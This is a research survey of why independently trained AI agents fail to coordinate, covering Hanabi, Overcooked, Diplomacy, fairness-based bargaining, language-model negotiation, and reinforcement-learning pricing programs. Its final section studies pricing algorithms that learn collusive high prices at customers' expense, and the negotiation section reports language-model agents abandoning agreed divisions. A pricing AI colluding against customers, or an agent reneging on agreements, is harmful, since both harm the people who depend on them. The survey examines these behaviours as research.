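| Training partners | With a human model | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three skill levels | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
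| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Three skill levels, four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

The number of seeds mattered less than the range of skill. With all three skill levels, agents delivered 8.4 soups with the human model when their training partners came from four seeds, 10.6 with 32 seeds and 10.8 with 128. Twelve partners from four runs therefore helped far more than 32 fully trained partners from 32 runs. If agents had failed mainly because they had met too few conventions, the partners from 32 runs should have helped more. Practice with slow or idle partners seems to have made the agents less brittle, although half-trained partners may also have followed any one convention less consistently.

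Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent also delivered the most soups when the partner was a person. In this study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents to those trained in self-play, in a population or with a human model.

### Steering self-play with a few observations

A developer that knows which group its agent will join may need only a small sample of that group's behaviour. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, kept self-play but added a reward for matching observed actions. Each agent maximises

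expected reward + λ Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum covers the observed pairs of situation s and action a, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would take that action, and λ sets how much the observations count.

In one test, ten agents drove around a small grid to reach goals and lost points if they collided. Over 20 runs, ordinary self-play produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. An agent from a left-driving run did badly among nine right-driving agents. Adding 20 observations of the group, two per driver, to self-play was enough for training to produce an agent that drove on the group's side of the road. An agent that only imitated those 20 observations drove poorly, because they covered very few of the situations it met.

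In a small game, one observation can change which choice all the agents settle on. Five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If two start on A and three on B, an agent on A matches one other and would match three by switching, so all five end on B. If the developer sees one member of the target group choose A and responds by changing one agent's starting choice from B to A, three agents start on A and two on B, and all five end on A.

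The observation should affect only the start of training, or fade out later. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that if one agent has to choose A throughout, the other four can settle on B, and this outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game. They also proved a result for two-player games in which moving closer to a convention always brings the partner's best reply closer to it too. If players keep switching to their best replies and this process always converges, starting from the observed actions never shrinks the convention's basin of attraction, and some observations enlarge it. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) summarises this as showing that such data can only help, but the proof covers only games that meet those conditions.

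A harder test used a stag hunt on a grid, where agents earned 1 point for stepping on a plant and 5 points each for catching the stag together. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run. The researchers created hunters by temporarily changing the rewards, so that plants earned nothing and hunting alone earned a little. They then trained new agents under the original rewards, using observations of the hunters, and these agents often learned to hunt. Joint hunting was therefore stable under the original rewards, but training almost never reached it without help.

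This is strong evidence of path dependence, because a little information about other agents changed the equilibrium while the game and the basic learning method stayed the same. The researchers kept the extra term on throughout training, so the effect doesn't come purely from the starting point. The method also assumes that the group is already at an equilibrium. Carroll and colleagues object that people often play suboptimally, so they used human data only to build partners, not to guide the agent's own policy.

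### Relabelling the partners

Other-Play relabels a partner during self-play so that agents gain no reward from arbitrary codes. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Hammond, Craggs and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relabelling to create more varied training partners. It starts with frozen agents that already use codes and relabels each one to produce versions with different codes. The new agent has to learn to play with all of them. In Hanabi, one partner yields 120 versions.

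The first experiment used a two-round game with ten levers, in which players see each other's first choice before the second round. The training partners used only five of the levers, say 1 to 5, while the test partners used all ten. Without relabelling, the agent averaged 1.2 points in training but only 0.6 in the test. It would get these scores if it matched its partner on the five levers it knew a fifth of the time in the first round and every time in the second, but never on the other five. With relabelling, it averaged 1.1 in both training and the test, matching a tenth of the time in the first round and then copying the partner's choice. The method and the game were the same, so the difference came from the training partners.

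The Hanabi test used 13 SAD agents and 12 agents trained by independent Q-learning. New agents trained with some members of one population, then played with the rest of that population. The table gives average scores, first without relabelling and then with it.

| Training partners | SAD | Independent Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8.15, 9.12 | 11.52, 11.84 |
| Six | 13.09, 15.40 | 15.04, 16.08 |
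| All but two | 14.69, 16.34 | 15.34, 15.95 |

Relabelling helped in every case. However, training with 120 relabelled versions of one SAD partner added only about 1 point, while training with five more SAD partners added about 5, so agents from separate runs evidently differ in more than their colour codes. These gains are only roughly comparable because the groups of test partners were not identical.

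The benefit of relabelling also depends on the new partner. Relabelling the SAD partners used in training raised the agents' score with Other-Play agents from 15.69 to 17.72, but lowered their score with off-belief learning agents. Hammond and colleagues suggest that the agents did worse because they had learned to give fewer colour hints, which could trigger unexpected replies from relabelled partners. Off-belief learning agents depend on those hints for literal information about their cards.

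### What a population leaves out

An agent can learn from its training partners only about behaviour that at least one of them shows. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. When a person tried to make tomato soup, a Fictitious Co-Play agent kept adding onions and produced worthless mixed soups. Its training partners had different conventions for making onion soup, but none preferred tomatoes.

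Training partners to differ from one another may still leave some strategies out. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains agents that do well in self-play but badly with one another. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) reports that a CoMeDi population never learned any strategy that used tomatoes. A generative model trained on that population's games produced partners that did not use tomatoes either. Agents trained with either set of partners generalised poorly to people.

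Extra seeds may also keep reaching the same few conventions. Sriraman and colleagues showed this in a matching game where four conventions earned the same reward but contained one, one, two and six compatible actions. If the partner chooses at random among the ten actions, an action from the largest group succeeds 60 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for an action that is the only one in its convention. Early learning therefore favours the largest group, and most of the self-play runs ended there. When the researchers sorted the agents by convention and gave each convention equal weight in training, scores with an evenly mixed test population rose by up to 40 percent.

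Reweighting cannot add a convention that no run has reached. If training reaches a convention with probability p, then N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 2 percent, the chance of missing it is 52 percent with 32 runs and 8 percent with 128. In the stag hunt on a grid, any population trained by ordinary self-play would probably contain no hunters.

Relabelling helps if the missing conventions are symmetric versions of ones already in the population. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's tests, a speaker could use any of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. Assigning a different symbol to each landmark allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 conventions, so 32 runs would cover less than half a percent of them. Relabelling a single trained speaker's symbols would produce them all. But relabelling can't turn a cook who makes onion soup into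 one who refuses to use onions, unless onions are interchangeable with another ingredient in the game.

### Robustness and adaptation

An agent can cope with many conventions by playing so that its partner's convention matters less, which is usually called robustness, or by working out the convention during play and changing its behaviour, which is usually called adaptation. A hare hunter, whose payoff never depends on its partner, is robust but does not adapt. The relabelled agent in the lever game does adapt, since a player that ignored its partner's first choice could average only 0.2 points over two rounds with all ten partners. In Hanabi, the same training method made agents avoid colour hints, which is closer to robustness. A frozen policy can be both robust and adaptive if it has a memory of the current game.

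Average scores do not distinguish adaptive agents from robust ones. A more direct test would give a frozen agent the record of an earlier partner that used a different convention. An adaptive agent should then wrongly follow the earlier partner's convention, while a robust one should play much as before.

Yu and colleagues made Hanabi agents more compatible by replacing 20 percent of the partner's moves with random ones during the last 100 of 500 rounds of training. Average cross-play scores with agents trained by the same method rose from 13.55 to 15.72 for independent Q-learning, from 7.70 to 11.38 for a related method called VDN, and from 14.12 to 14.70 for SAD. Scores with agents trained by other methods also rose. Random moves do not teach an agent new conventions, so the gains must have come from agents becoming less brittle or relying less on their training partner's conventions.

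### Partners that can also adapt

Agents trained only with fixed partners learn to follow their partner's choices, which can fail when a new partner has also learned to follow. Suppose two drivers meet repeatedly, and each copies the side the other chose last time. If one starts on the left and the other on the right, they both switch sides at every meeting and never get past each other.

Sriraman and colleagues designed ConventionPlay for partners that can follow some conventions but not others. It trains agents in stages:

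1. Train 30 or 40 self-play agents with different seeds. Each follows one fixed convention.
2. Pair all of them, record the scores in a cross-play matrix, and group the agents into conventions. The researchers set the number of groups from their knowledge of the task.
3. Choose a random subset of at least two conventions, but not all of them, and train an agent with partners from that subset. Repeat with other subsets. This produces adaptive agents of limited ability.
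4. Train the final agent with both the fixed agents and the limited adaptive ones.

The final agent cannot tell at first whether its partner could switch to a more valuable convention, so it learns to try that convention and to adopt the partner's if the partner does not follow.

The researchers used three tasks: choosing matching actions over 20 rounds, meeting at one of six landmarks, and building an object in one of five ways. The table covers the versions in which every convention had a different value. Each cell shows two scores as percentages of the best score achievable with the partner. The first is for Fictitious Co-Play, and the second is for the version of ConventionPlay that groups agents by similar rows of the matrix.

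| Task | Fixed partners | Trained adaptive partners | Hand-coded adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 95, 86 | 39, 81 | 49, 51 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 87, 97 | 75, 91 | 63, 78 |
| Building an object | 53, 63 | 18, 67 | 28, 68 |

The large gains with adaptive partners show that learning to follow is not enough. In the building task, agents trained by other methods often got stuck because each waited for the other to commit. However, testing the partner uses up rounds. When a partner in the matching game kept to the least valuable convention, ConventionPlay tried alternatives for three to six of the 20 rounds before following, while most other methods took one to three.

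ConventionPlay probably has an advantage with the trained adaptive partners, because they came from the same sampling procedure it uses in training. The hand-coded partners are a fairer test, and with them the gain in the matching game was too small to distinguish from chance. All three tasks also have at most eight known conventions, and the training runs found enough of them to build the groups. ConventionPlay improves how an agent uses the conventions already in its population, but does not solve the problem of finding them.

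### Human-like partners in Hanabi

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, compared several of these approaches using the same test partners. They trained networks to imitate players in 101,096 two-player Hanabi games from an online community. Pairs of agents trained only by imitation lost all their lives in 11 to 18 percent of games. They then trained the agents further through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated behaviour. This cut the rate to about 0.1 percent or less, and the agents still predicted 63 percent of human moves correctly.

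Other researchers can test their agents in 1,000 games with these human-like partners, but cannot download the partners or train with them. They may train their agents on 1,858 of the human two-player games. A game scores zero if the players lose all their lives.

| Agent | Human games used | Average score with human-like partners |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Trained with an imitation model | 1,858 | 19.41 |
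| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Imitation only | 1,858 | 2.12 |

The human-like agents averaged 22.76 with one another. Fictitious Co-Play trained with 144 partners, four copies from each of 36 runs, yet it scored well below an agent trained with one model of the target group. An agent trained with an imitation model of the full dataset scored 22.59. This supports Lerer and Peysakhovich's argument that data from the right group can be more useful than many arbitrary partners. The comparison is imperfect because the agents differed in network design and the researchers trained Fictitious Co-Play with only one seed. Off-belief learning scored even higher without any human data, so an agent can play well with a group without copying its convention.

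All the human games come from players who use variations of one published set of conventions, so a high score shows compatibility with that community and not with people in general. Dizdarević and colleagues also have not yet tested their human-like agents with real people.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports an earlier test with human Hanabi players, who did not know which of their partners were AI agents. Two agents trained with human data outscored human experts when paired with a wide range of players. The agents tended to do better than the experts with non-expert partners, but the experts did clearly better with other experts. However, each group played only a small number of games.

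## Experiments in Diplomacy and bargaining

In Hanabi and Overcooked, two agents with incompatible conventions lose points together. When agents' interests conflict, others usually gain from such a failure, so an agent that doesn't share the others' conventions can lose to agents that do, even if it plays very well with copies of itself. Researchers have studied this mainly in Diplomacy, a board game set in early twentieth-century Europe.

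### Why an attack and its support must match

In Diplomacy, seven players control armies and fleets on a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A player wins outright by holding 18 centres. Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit's hold or move, or help carry an army across water. In no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages, players can signal their intentions only through their orders.

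One unit cannot push out an equally strong defender, so an attack usually needs support, often from another player's unit. The support only counts if it is ordered for the exact move the attacker makes. Suppose England and France each have a unit next to the same German province. They can take it if one attacks and the other supports, but not if both attack or both support. If there is a second German province they could attack instead, they have four workable plans. If two agents come from separate training runs and each is equally likely to have learned any of the four, their plans would match a quarter of the time, and Germany would benefit the rest of the time.

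If nobody wins outright, a player's score is the square of its number of centres divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. A player with 10 centres facing six players with 4 each scores 100/196, or 51 percent. The seven scores add up to 100 percent, so equally strong players average 14.3 percent.

### One agent among six others

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent called SearchBot. It uses a network trained on 46,148 human games to imitate human play, then improves on that play by searching one turn ahead. SearchBot's average score was 26.6 percent in 116 anonymous games on a Diplomacy website.

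Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without using any human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so one network proposes a short list for each player and another estimates how good the resulting positions would be. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the listed options and plays its own part in that equilibrium. Training adjusts both networks to fit the result. DORA also searches for better orders by changing those of a few neighbouring units at a time.

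In the main test, one agent played against six copies of another. The table gives the lone agent's average score in percent. The last agent listed began training from human play.

| Lone agent | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human-started agent | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0 percent, a little less than an equal share of 14.3 percent, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1 percent. If either agent were simply the better player, it should have scored more than an equal share when outnumbered six to one, but both scored less.

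Two runs of DORA with different seeds were also incompatible. A lone agent from the first run scored 7.5 percent among six from the second, and a lone agent from the second scored 3.2 percent among six from the first. Both runs used the same method and no human data, so this looks like path dependence. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that different runs may reach different equilibria, but two runs can't show how many there are. The scores also don't separate the effect of conflicting conventions from that of brittleness in positions created by six unfamiliar players.

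### Starting from human play

To see whether the starting point matters, Bakhtin and colleagues also started training from networks that imitated human play. The best resulting agent scored 36.3 percent against six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score, but only 3.2 percent against six DORAs. A SearchBot retrained with the same network design scored 13.9 percent, so the design doesn't explain the high score.

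The human-started agent differed from DORA in more than its starting point. In its training games, it always took its proposed orders from the original imitation network and skipped the search for new orders. Its training also stopped after 50,000 updates, compared with 600,000 for DORA.

Two agents allow a closer comparison because both updated their proposals, skipped the search for new orders and trained for 300,000 updates. Against six SearchBots, the one that started from human play scored 18.6 percent and the one that started from scratch scored 3.5 percent. The starting point mattered, but the agent that started from scratch may have learned less in the same time. Another 60,000 updates with the search for new orders raised its score to 8.0 percent.

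The human-started agent with fixed proposals did worse among SearchBots as training continued, scoring 36.3 percent after 50,000 updates, 34.3 percent after 100,000 and 28.4 percent after 300,000. More self-play should make an agent stronger, so the decline suggests that the agent's play was becoming less like its opponents'.

### Why two-player Diplomacy is different

DORA did not have this problem in France against Austria, a popular two-player variant of Diplomacy with the same map and rules. Five leading players, ranked between 1st and 29th on a Diplomacy website, played 26 games against a DORA agent trained from scratch on this variant. The agent won 87 percent of the points, or 78 percent after a correction for luck.

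In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and this makes equilibria from different training runs interchangeable. Let u(a, b) be the first player's payoff when the players use strategies a and b, and suppose that one run ends at the equilibrium (a, b) and another at (a′, b′). The second player can't gain by switching from b to b′ against a, so u(a, b) ≤ u(a, b′). The first player can't gain by switching from a′ to a against b′, so u(a, b′) ≤ u(a′, b′). Therefore

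u(a, b) ≤ u(a, b′) ≤ u(a′, b′).

The same argument with the two equilibria swapped gives u(a′, b′) ≤ u(a′, b) ≤ u(a, b), so all four payoffs are equal. An agent from one run does as well against an opponent from the other run as against its own training partner. This guarantee applies only to exact equilibria, and DORA's strategy was not one. An agent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained to beat DORA did so about 90 percent of the time.

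Diplomacy's seven players compete for a fixed total score, but two of them can lose together to a third, as England and France do when their orders don't match. Self-play has also produced very strong agents for six-player poker, where players have much less reason to cooperate, so the number of players is not the whole explanation.

### Anchoring training to human play

A developer that knows which equilibrium its agent will meet can try to keep training close to it. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, did this with an agent called Diplodocus. In training, each player maximises

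expected score − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)],

where the sum covers the available actions, π(a) is the probability that the player chooses action a, and τ(a) is the probability that a network trained on about 46,000 human games gives it. This network is the anchor. The penalty is zero if the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows as the player favours moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets its weight. Lerer and Peysakhovich's reward for matching observed actions works in a similar way.

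Suppose two allies have to choose between a northern and a southern attack. They get 1 each if they match and 0 otherwise, and people choose north 80 percent of the time. Without the penalty, an early lean towards either option can decide the outcome. With it, learning can settle only where the probability x of choosing north satisfies

x = 0.8 exp(x/λ) / [0.8 exp(x/λ) + 0.2 exp((1 − x)/λ)].

At λ = 0.25, the only solution has both players going north with probability about 0.995, whatever their initial lean. At λ = 0.1, there is also a stable solution in which they nearly always go south. A weak anchor therefore selects the human convention only if training starts near that convention. Diplodocus uses an anchor and also starts training from human play.

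The researchers trained two versions, each with a mixture of large and small values of λ, so that the agents would model some players as staying close to human habits and others as pursuing points more freely. In actual games, Diplodocus used a small λ.

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an AI was playing but not which player it was. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 percent, compared with 23 percent for an agent trained as a best response to imitated human play and 13 percent for DORA. Each agent played 50 games, and the standard errors of the scores were 3 or 4 points. The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by rating among the 43 participants who had played at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the results do not conclusively show that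 Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than the best-response agent.

Diplodocus and DORA differ in both their start and the anchor, so a better control is an agent with a human start but no anchor. In games with a varied population of AI agents, this control had an average score of 15 percent, compared with 28 and 29 percent for the two versions of Diplodocus and 13 percent for DORA. As training continued, the control also became worse at predicting human moves, while the version of Diplodocus with the stronger anchor stayed accurate. The effect of a human start alone therefore seems to fade during training.

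Three expert players reviewed games from the tournament without knowing which agent had played them. One thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do, which fits a conflict of conventions. But all three criticised its basic play, and one noted that DORA blundered even when working alone. Its poor result with people therefore probably came from weak play as well as unfamiliar conventions.

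Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) later used a human-like anchor to fine-tune DipLLM, a language model that plays no-press Diplomacy. They drew pairs of agents from a population of five and played one copy of the first against six copies of the second. DipLLM averaged 23.0 percent and Cicero, an earlier agent also trained with an anchor, averaged 20.8 percent. The human-started agent without an anchor averaged 6.6 percent and DORA 5.7 percent. None of these agents searched ahead during the games. DipLLM and Cicero also use much larger networks, so the anchor may not be the only reason for their lead.

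Tests against only one set of opponents can't show how an agent's performance depends on the other players. In the version of Diplomacy with messages, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had selected language models play France in 20 games each against an identical line-up. The models can be compared against that line-up, but their ranking might be different against another.

### Agents with different standards of fairness

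An anchor helps only if there is an existing convention to copy. There may be none when two companies' negotiating agents first meet, even if both companies trained their agents to be fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies normative disagreement, in which agents follow different principles for choosing among outcomes that would benefit both sides.

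Suppose two agents must agree on one of two contracts, and get nothing if they choose differently. The payoffs come from a game in the paper, with the first agent's payoff listed first.

| First agent chooses | Second agent chooses contract A | Second agent chooses contract B |
|---|---|---|
| Contract A | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Contract B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both contracts are equilibria, but three standards for choosing between them give different results. A utilitarian standard maximises the total payoff, so it selects A, which is worth 5 rather than 4. An egalitarian standard maximises the lower payoff, so it selects B, where the worse-off agent gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash standard maximises the product of the payoffs, which is 4 for either contract. It selects a shared coin toss between them, because the average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, whose product is 4.5.

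Two utilitarian agents always agree, and so do two egalitarian ones. In a mixed pair, the utilitarian agent chooses contract A and the egalitarian agent chooses contract B, so they reach no deal and get nothing. The first agent gets more under A and the second gets more under B, so when the first is egalitarian and the second utilitarian, they fail to agree even though each chooses the contract that favours the other.

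If half of all developers use one of these standards and half use the other, the agents average 3 and 1.5 in self-play. In cross-play, their standards match only half the time, and they average 1.5 and 0.75.

The earlier battle of the sexes game doesn't have this problem if both players can act on the same coin toss. Its payoffs are symmetric, so every standard that ignores which player gets which payoff selects a fair toss. But asymmetric payoffs are common. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) considers two agents that plan routes and can benefit from cooperating, and finds that the routes they should take may depend on which of four bargaining standards they use.

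### Training agents to bargain

Stastny and colleagues found that independently trained agents typically still cooperated in cross-play when a game had a single cooperative outcome, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In asymmetric bargaining games, scores fell slightly when the agents shared a standard and sharply when they did not.

LOLA, one of the learning methods tested, takes the partner's learning into account but has no built-in standard of fairness. In a repeated version of the contract game, separate LOLA runs settled on different contracts and then failed in cross-play, so a different seed was enough to cause the conflict. With the other method, developers choose the standard explicitly, but training did not always follow it. Some runs meant to maximise the total payoff learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them.

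A larger test used a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. They can take some coins only together, and these benefit one player more than the other. Each player can take other coins alone. Always taking the joint coins gives the highest total payoff, but under a standard that also counts inequality, the disadvantaged player may sometimes take a coin alone. Each agent cooperated according to its own standard and punished a partner that seemed to be cheating. In the table, 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards, and 0 is the result when cooperation fails.

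| Agent in one role | Partner maximises total | Partner counts inequality | Partner accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Counts inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The agents scored 0.12 because their standards clashed. They mistook some of their partner's fair moves for cheating and punished them. When the roles were reversed, agents with the same two standards scored 0.92, presumably because the disadvantaged player then claimed less than its partner was willing to give.

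Agents that accept both standards follow an extra rule, which Stastny and colleagues call norm-adaptive. If the partner seems to be following a different standard on the agent's list, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits no standard on the list. In the contract game, two such agents that disagree have an even chance of matching each time they both pick again, so they need two tries on average. The random choice also stops them from swapping standards forever, as the two drivers did when they kept copying each other.

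However, a flexible agent can get less than a stubborn one. Two flexible agents are equally likely to agree on either contract, so they average 3 and 1.5, ignoring the rounds lost before they agree. If the other agent stays flexible, the first can get 4 by insisting on A, and the second can get 2 by insisting on B. Each developer therefore gains by making its agent stubborn if the other agent is flexible. But both get nothing if both agents are stubborn, so choosing how flexible to make an agent is another game with several equilibria.

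The experiments also make the problem easier than it would be in practice, because the agents know each other's payoffs and the developers write the list of acceptable standards by hand. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that language-model agents make commitments to each other based on explicit values, but leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to have principles.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) argues that failure to reach a universally fair consensus comes from a mathematical limit on combining preferences, not a flaw in training. But both agents in the contract game prefer either contract to no deal, so they only need a way to settle on one, not an outcome that every standard ranks first.

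### Negotiation between language models

Separately trained language models may have similar ideas of a fair deal because they learn from a great deal of human text. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), agents agreed at least 99.3 percent of the time when both had a fair objective, and less often when only one did. However, this result does not test whether agents with competing definitions of fairness would agree.

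*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) used a game in which two players silently divide disks on a board. If they agree who should get a disk, that player receives its value, and otherwise both lose 20 percent of its value. Each disk can go to either player, so a game with ten disks has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equilibria. The language model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a cooperative strategy when paired with recorded human choices. Such models can apparently find some human focal points even when interests conflict.

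Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, found that different models can do better together than copies of the same model. Two agents exchanged up to five messages each and then bought resources for private projects from a common pool. If their joint demand for any resource exceeded the supply, neither earned anything. When their goals strongly conflicted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together earned 79.8 percent of the best possible joint reward. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini earned 68.2 percent, and two copies of Sonnet earned 63.7 percent.

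This result reverses the usual gap between self-play and cross-play. Copies of a language model have not adapted to each other by training in the game, so they have no private conventions to lose when paired with a different model. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour may help when goals conflict, and that ability matters more when goals are compatible. In the compatible case, GPT-5 Mini earned 94.0 percent with a copy of itself and 87.4 percent with the weaker Qwen 3.5 Flash.

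The models did share some habits. In 12.5 percent of rounds, both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource, and almost half of these rounds missed the best joint result. An equal split seems to be a focal point that is easy to agree on but often wasteful. Many other failures had nothing to do with fairness. In 41.7 percent of the rounds where demand exceeded supply, a language model reviewing the transcripts judged that an agent had abandoned an agreement. An agent that agrees to a division and then buys something else is unreliable, but that doesn't show it learned a different convention.

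People may also bargain differently once they learn how these agents behave. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people consistently proposed fair trades without an explicit incentive. The paper suggests that people may start to demand more when they realise they are facing a language model that readily makes concessions, and that repeated dealings with very aggressive agents could weaken human norms of fairness.

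## Pricing algorithms matched with new rivals

When two sellers fail to coordinate, they usually charge less, and their customers gain. Economists therefore worry that pricing programs may learn to coordinate on high prices without any agreement between the firms that own them. Wang and Wu proved that this can happen when sellers have a model of the game and synchronise their learning. The sellers described below have no such model and do not synchronise their learning.

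### Two sellers that learn to set prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues built the simulated market that most later studies use. In every round, two sellers each choose one of 15 prices at the same time. A unit costs 1 to make. The products are similar but not identical, so the cheaper seller gets more customers but not all of them. Some people buy nothing.

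If the game lasted one round and each seller charged the best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.473 and earn 0.223. This is the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.925 and earn 0.337 on each. The profit gain places a pair's average profit between the two:

profit gain = (average profit − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223).

The sellers use Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an estimated value for every price in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each round, the seller moves the entry it has just used 15 percent of the way towards

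profit + 0.95 × (highest value in the table for the new situation).

A seller either charges the price with the highest value or picks one at random. The chance of a random pick starts at 100 percent, falls to 67 percent after 100,000 rounds and is about 2 percent after a million. Training ends when both sellers' preferred prices in every situation have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

Across 1,000 sessions, the average profit gain was 85 percent. Both sellers ended on the same constant price in 28 percent of sessions and on two different constant prices in 37 percent. In the rest, prices cycled. The sessions differed only in their random choices, so the outcome was path dependent.

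### Pairing sellers from different sessions

Calvano and colleagues then gave trained sellers new rivals. They switched off the random picks but let the sellers keep updating their tables. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent and then rose quickly. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit than before. When the researchers switched the random picks back on, profit returned to its original level.

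Because those sellers were still learning, the experiment's results reflect both what they had learned before the new pairing and what they learned during it. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) separated the two by freezing the sellers' strategies before matching them with new rivals. With 20 prices and eight cost levels, trained pairs reached average profit gains between 70 and 87 percent. Frozen sellers with new rivals earned competitive profits on average, and more rounds of play did not raise them. When the new rivals' costs differed from those in training, the profit gain fell by an average of 72 percent. High profits returned only when the sellers could learn again, and the recovery took a long time.

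*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the frozen test with 1,024 trained pairs. It measured prices instead of profits, using an index that is 0 at a price of 1.473 and 1 at 1.925. Pairs that had trained together scored 0.669, or a price of about 1.775. If both sellers charge that price, the profit gain is about 87 percent, close to the earlier result. Across 2,000 random matchings of sellers from different pairs, the index was 0.134, or a price of about 1.53.

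Their explanation relies on the fact that frozen sellers make no random choices. The last two prices determine the next two, so play from each of the 225 situations follows a fixed path to either a constant pair of prices or a repeating cycle. They call these endings attractors. In 89.3 percent of the trained pairs, every situation led to the same attractor.

That path depends on both tables. Suppose that after a round of low prices, two sellers that trained together both move to 1.60, and then both move to 1.78. If one of them is matched with a new rival, the rival may respond to the same low prices with 1.50. The new pair then never reaches the prices of 1.60 from which the original seller would have gone up to 1.78.

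Newly matched sellers did just as badly when their old pairs had settled on the same price, with an index of 0.138, so differences in the old prices do not seem to explain the failure. Two sellers whose old pairs had both settled on a constant 1.78 would keep charging 1.78 if play began there, because each seller's table still gives that price for that situation. But the test averages over all 225 starting situations, and from most of them such sellers evidently do not reach the shared price.

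Much of the failure with new rivals looks more like brittleness than convention, although Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the high price a convention that the pair keeps. As random picks become rare, a pair visits only a few situations, and each seller's table keeps old or poor estimates for the rest. A new rival takes the seller into the situations with those estimates. Training sellers from many different starting prices, as Gessler and colleagues did with cooks, could show how much of the failure comes from brittleness.

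The number of available prices also affects how much the seed matters. With 15 prices, the index varied across pairs with a standard deviation of 0.13. With 100 or 200 prices and the same amount of training, the average index fell to about 0.23 and the standard deviation to below 0.003, so nearly every run ended with almost the same index. However, larger tables need more training, so these sellers may have learned less.

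### Whether the sellers punish price cuts

Many economists call high prices collusion only when a threat of punishment sustains them. Calvano and colleagues argue that their sellers learned to punish price cuts. To test this, the researchers forced one seller to undercut the other for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round. In most cases, prices returned to normal after five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

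They also found that after a small forced price cut, both sellers charged even less than the cut price. A system that merely drifts back to its resting point would not be expected to do this. When the sellers gave much less weight to future profits, which should make later punishment matter less to them, the profit gain fell to 16 percent. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues later reaffirmed in *Algorithmic Collusion* that sellers which explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

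Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the response to a price cut, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of their pairs. When they instead forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other seller still cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, on average to about 1.51. Prices then returned to normal as they had after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same reaction to price rises. A pair with only one attractor will return to it after any disturbance, so the return alone is not evidence of a threat.

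Three further tests also count against punishment:

- The researchers paired each seller with a grim-trigger program, which charges a high price until someone undercuts it. Within four rounds, 77 percent of the sellers had undercut it.
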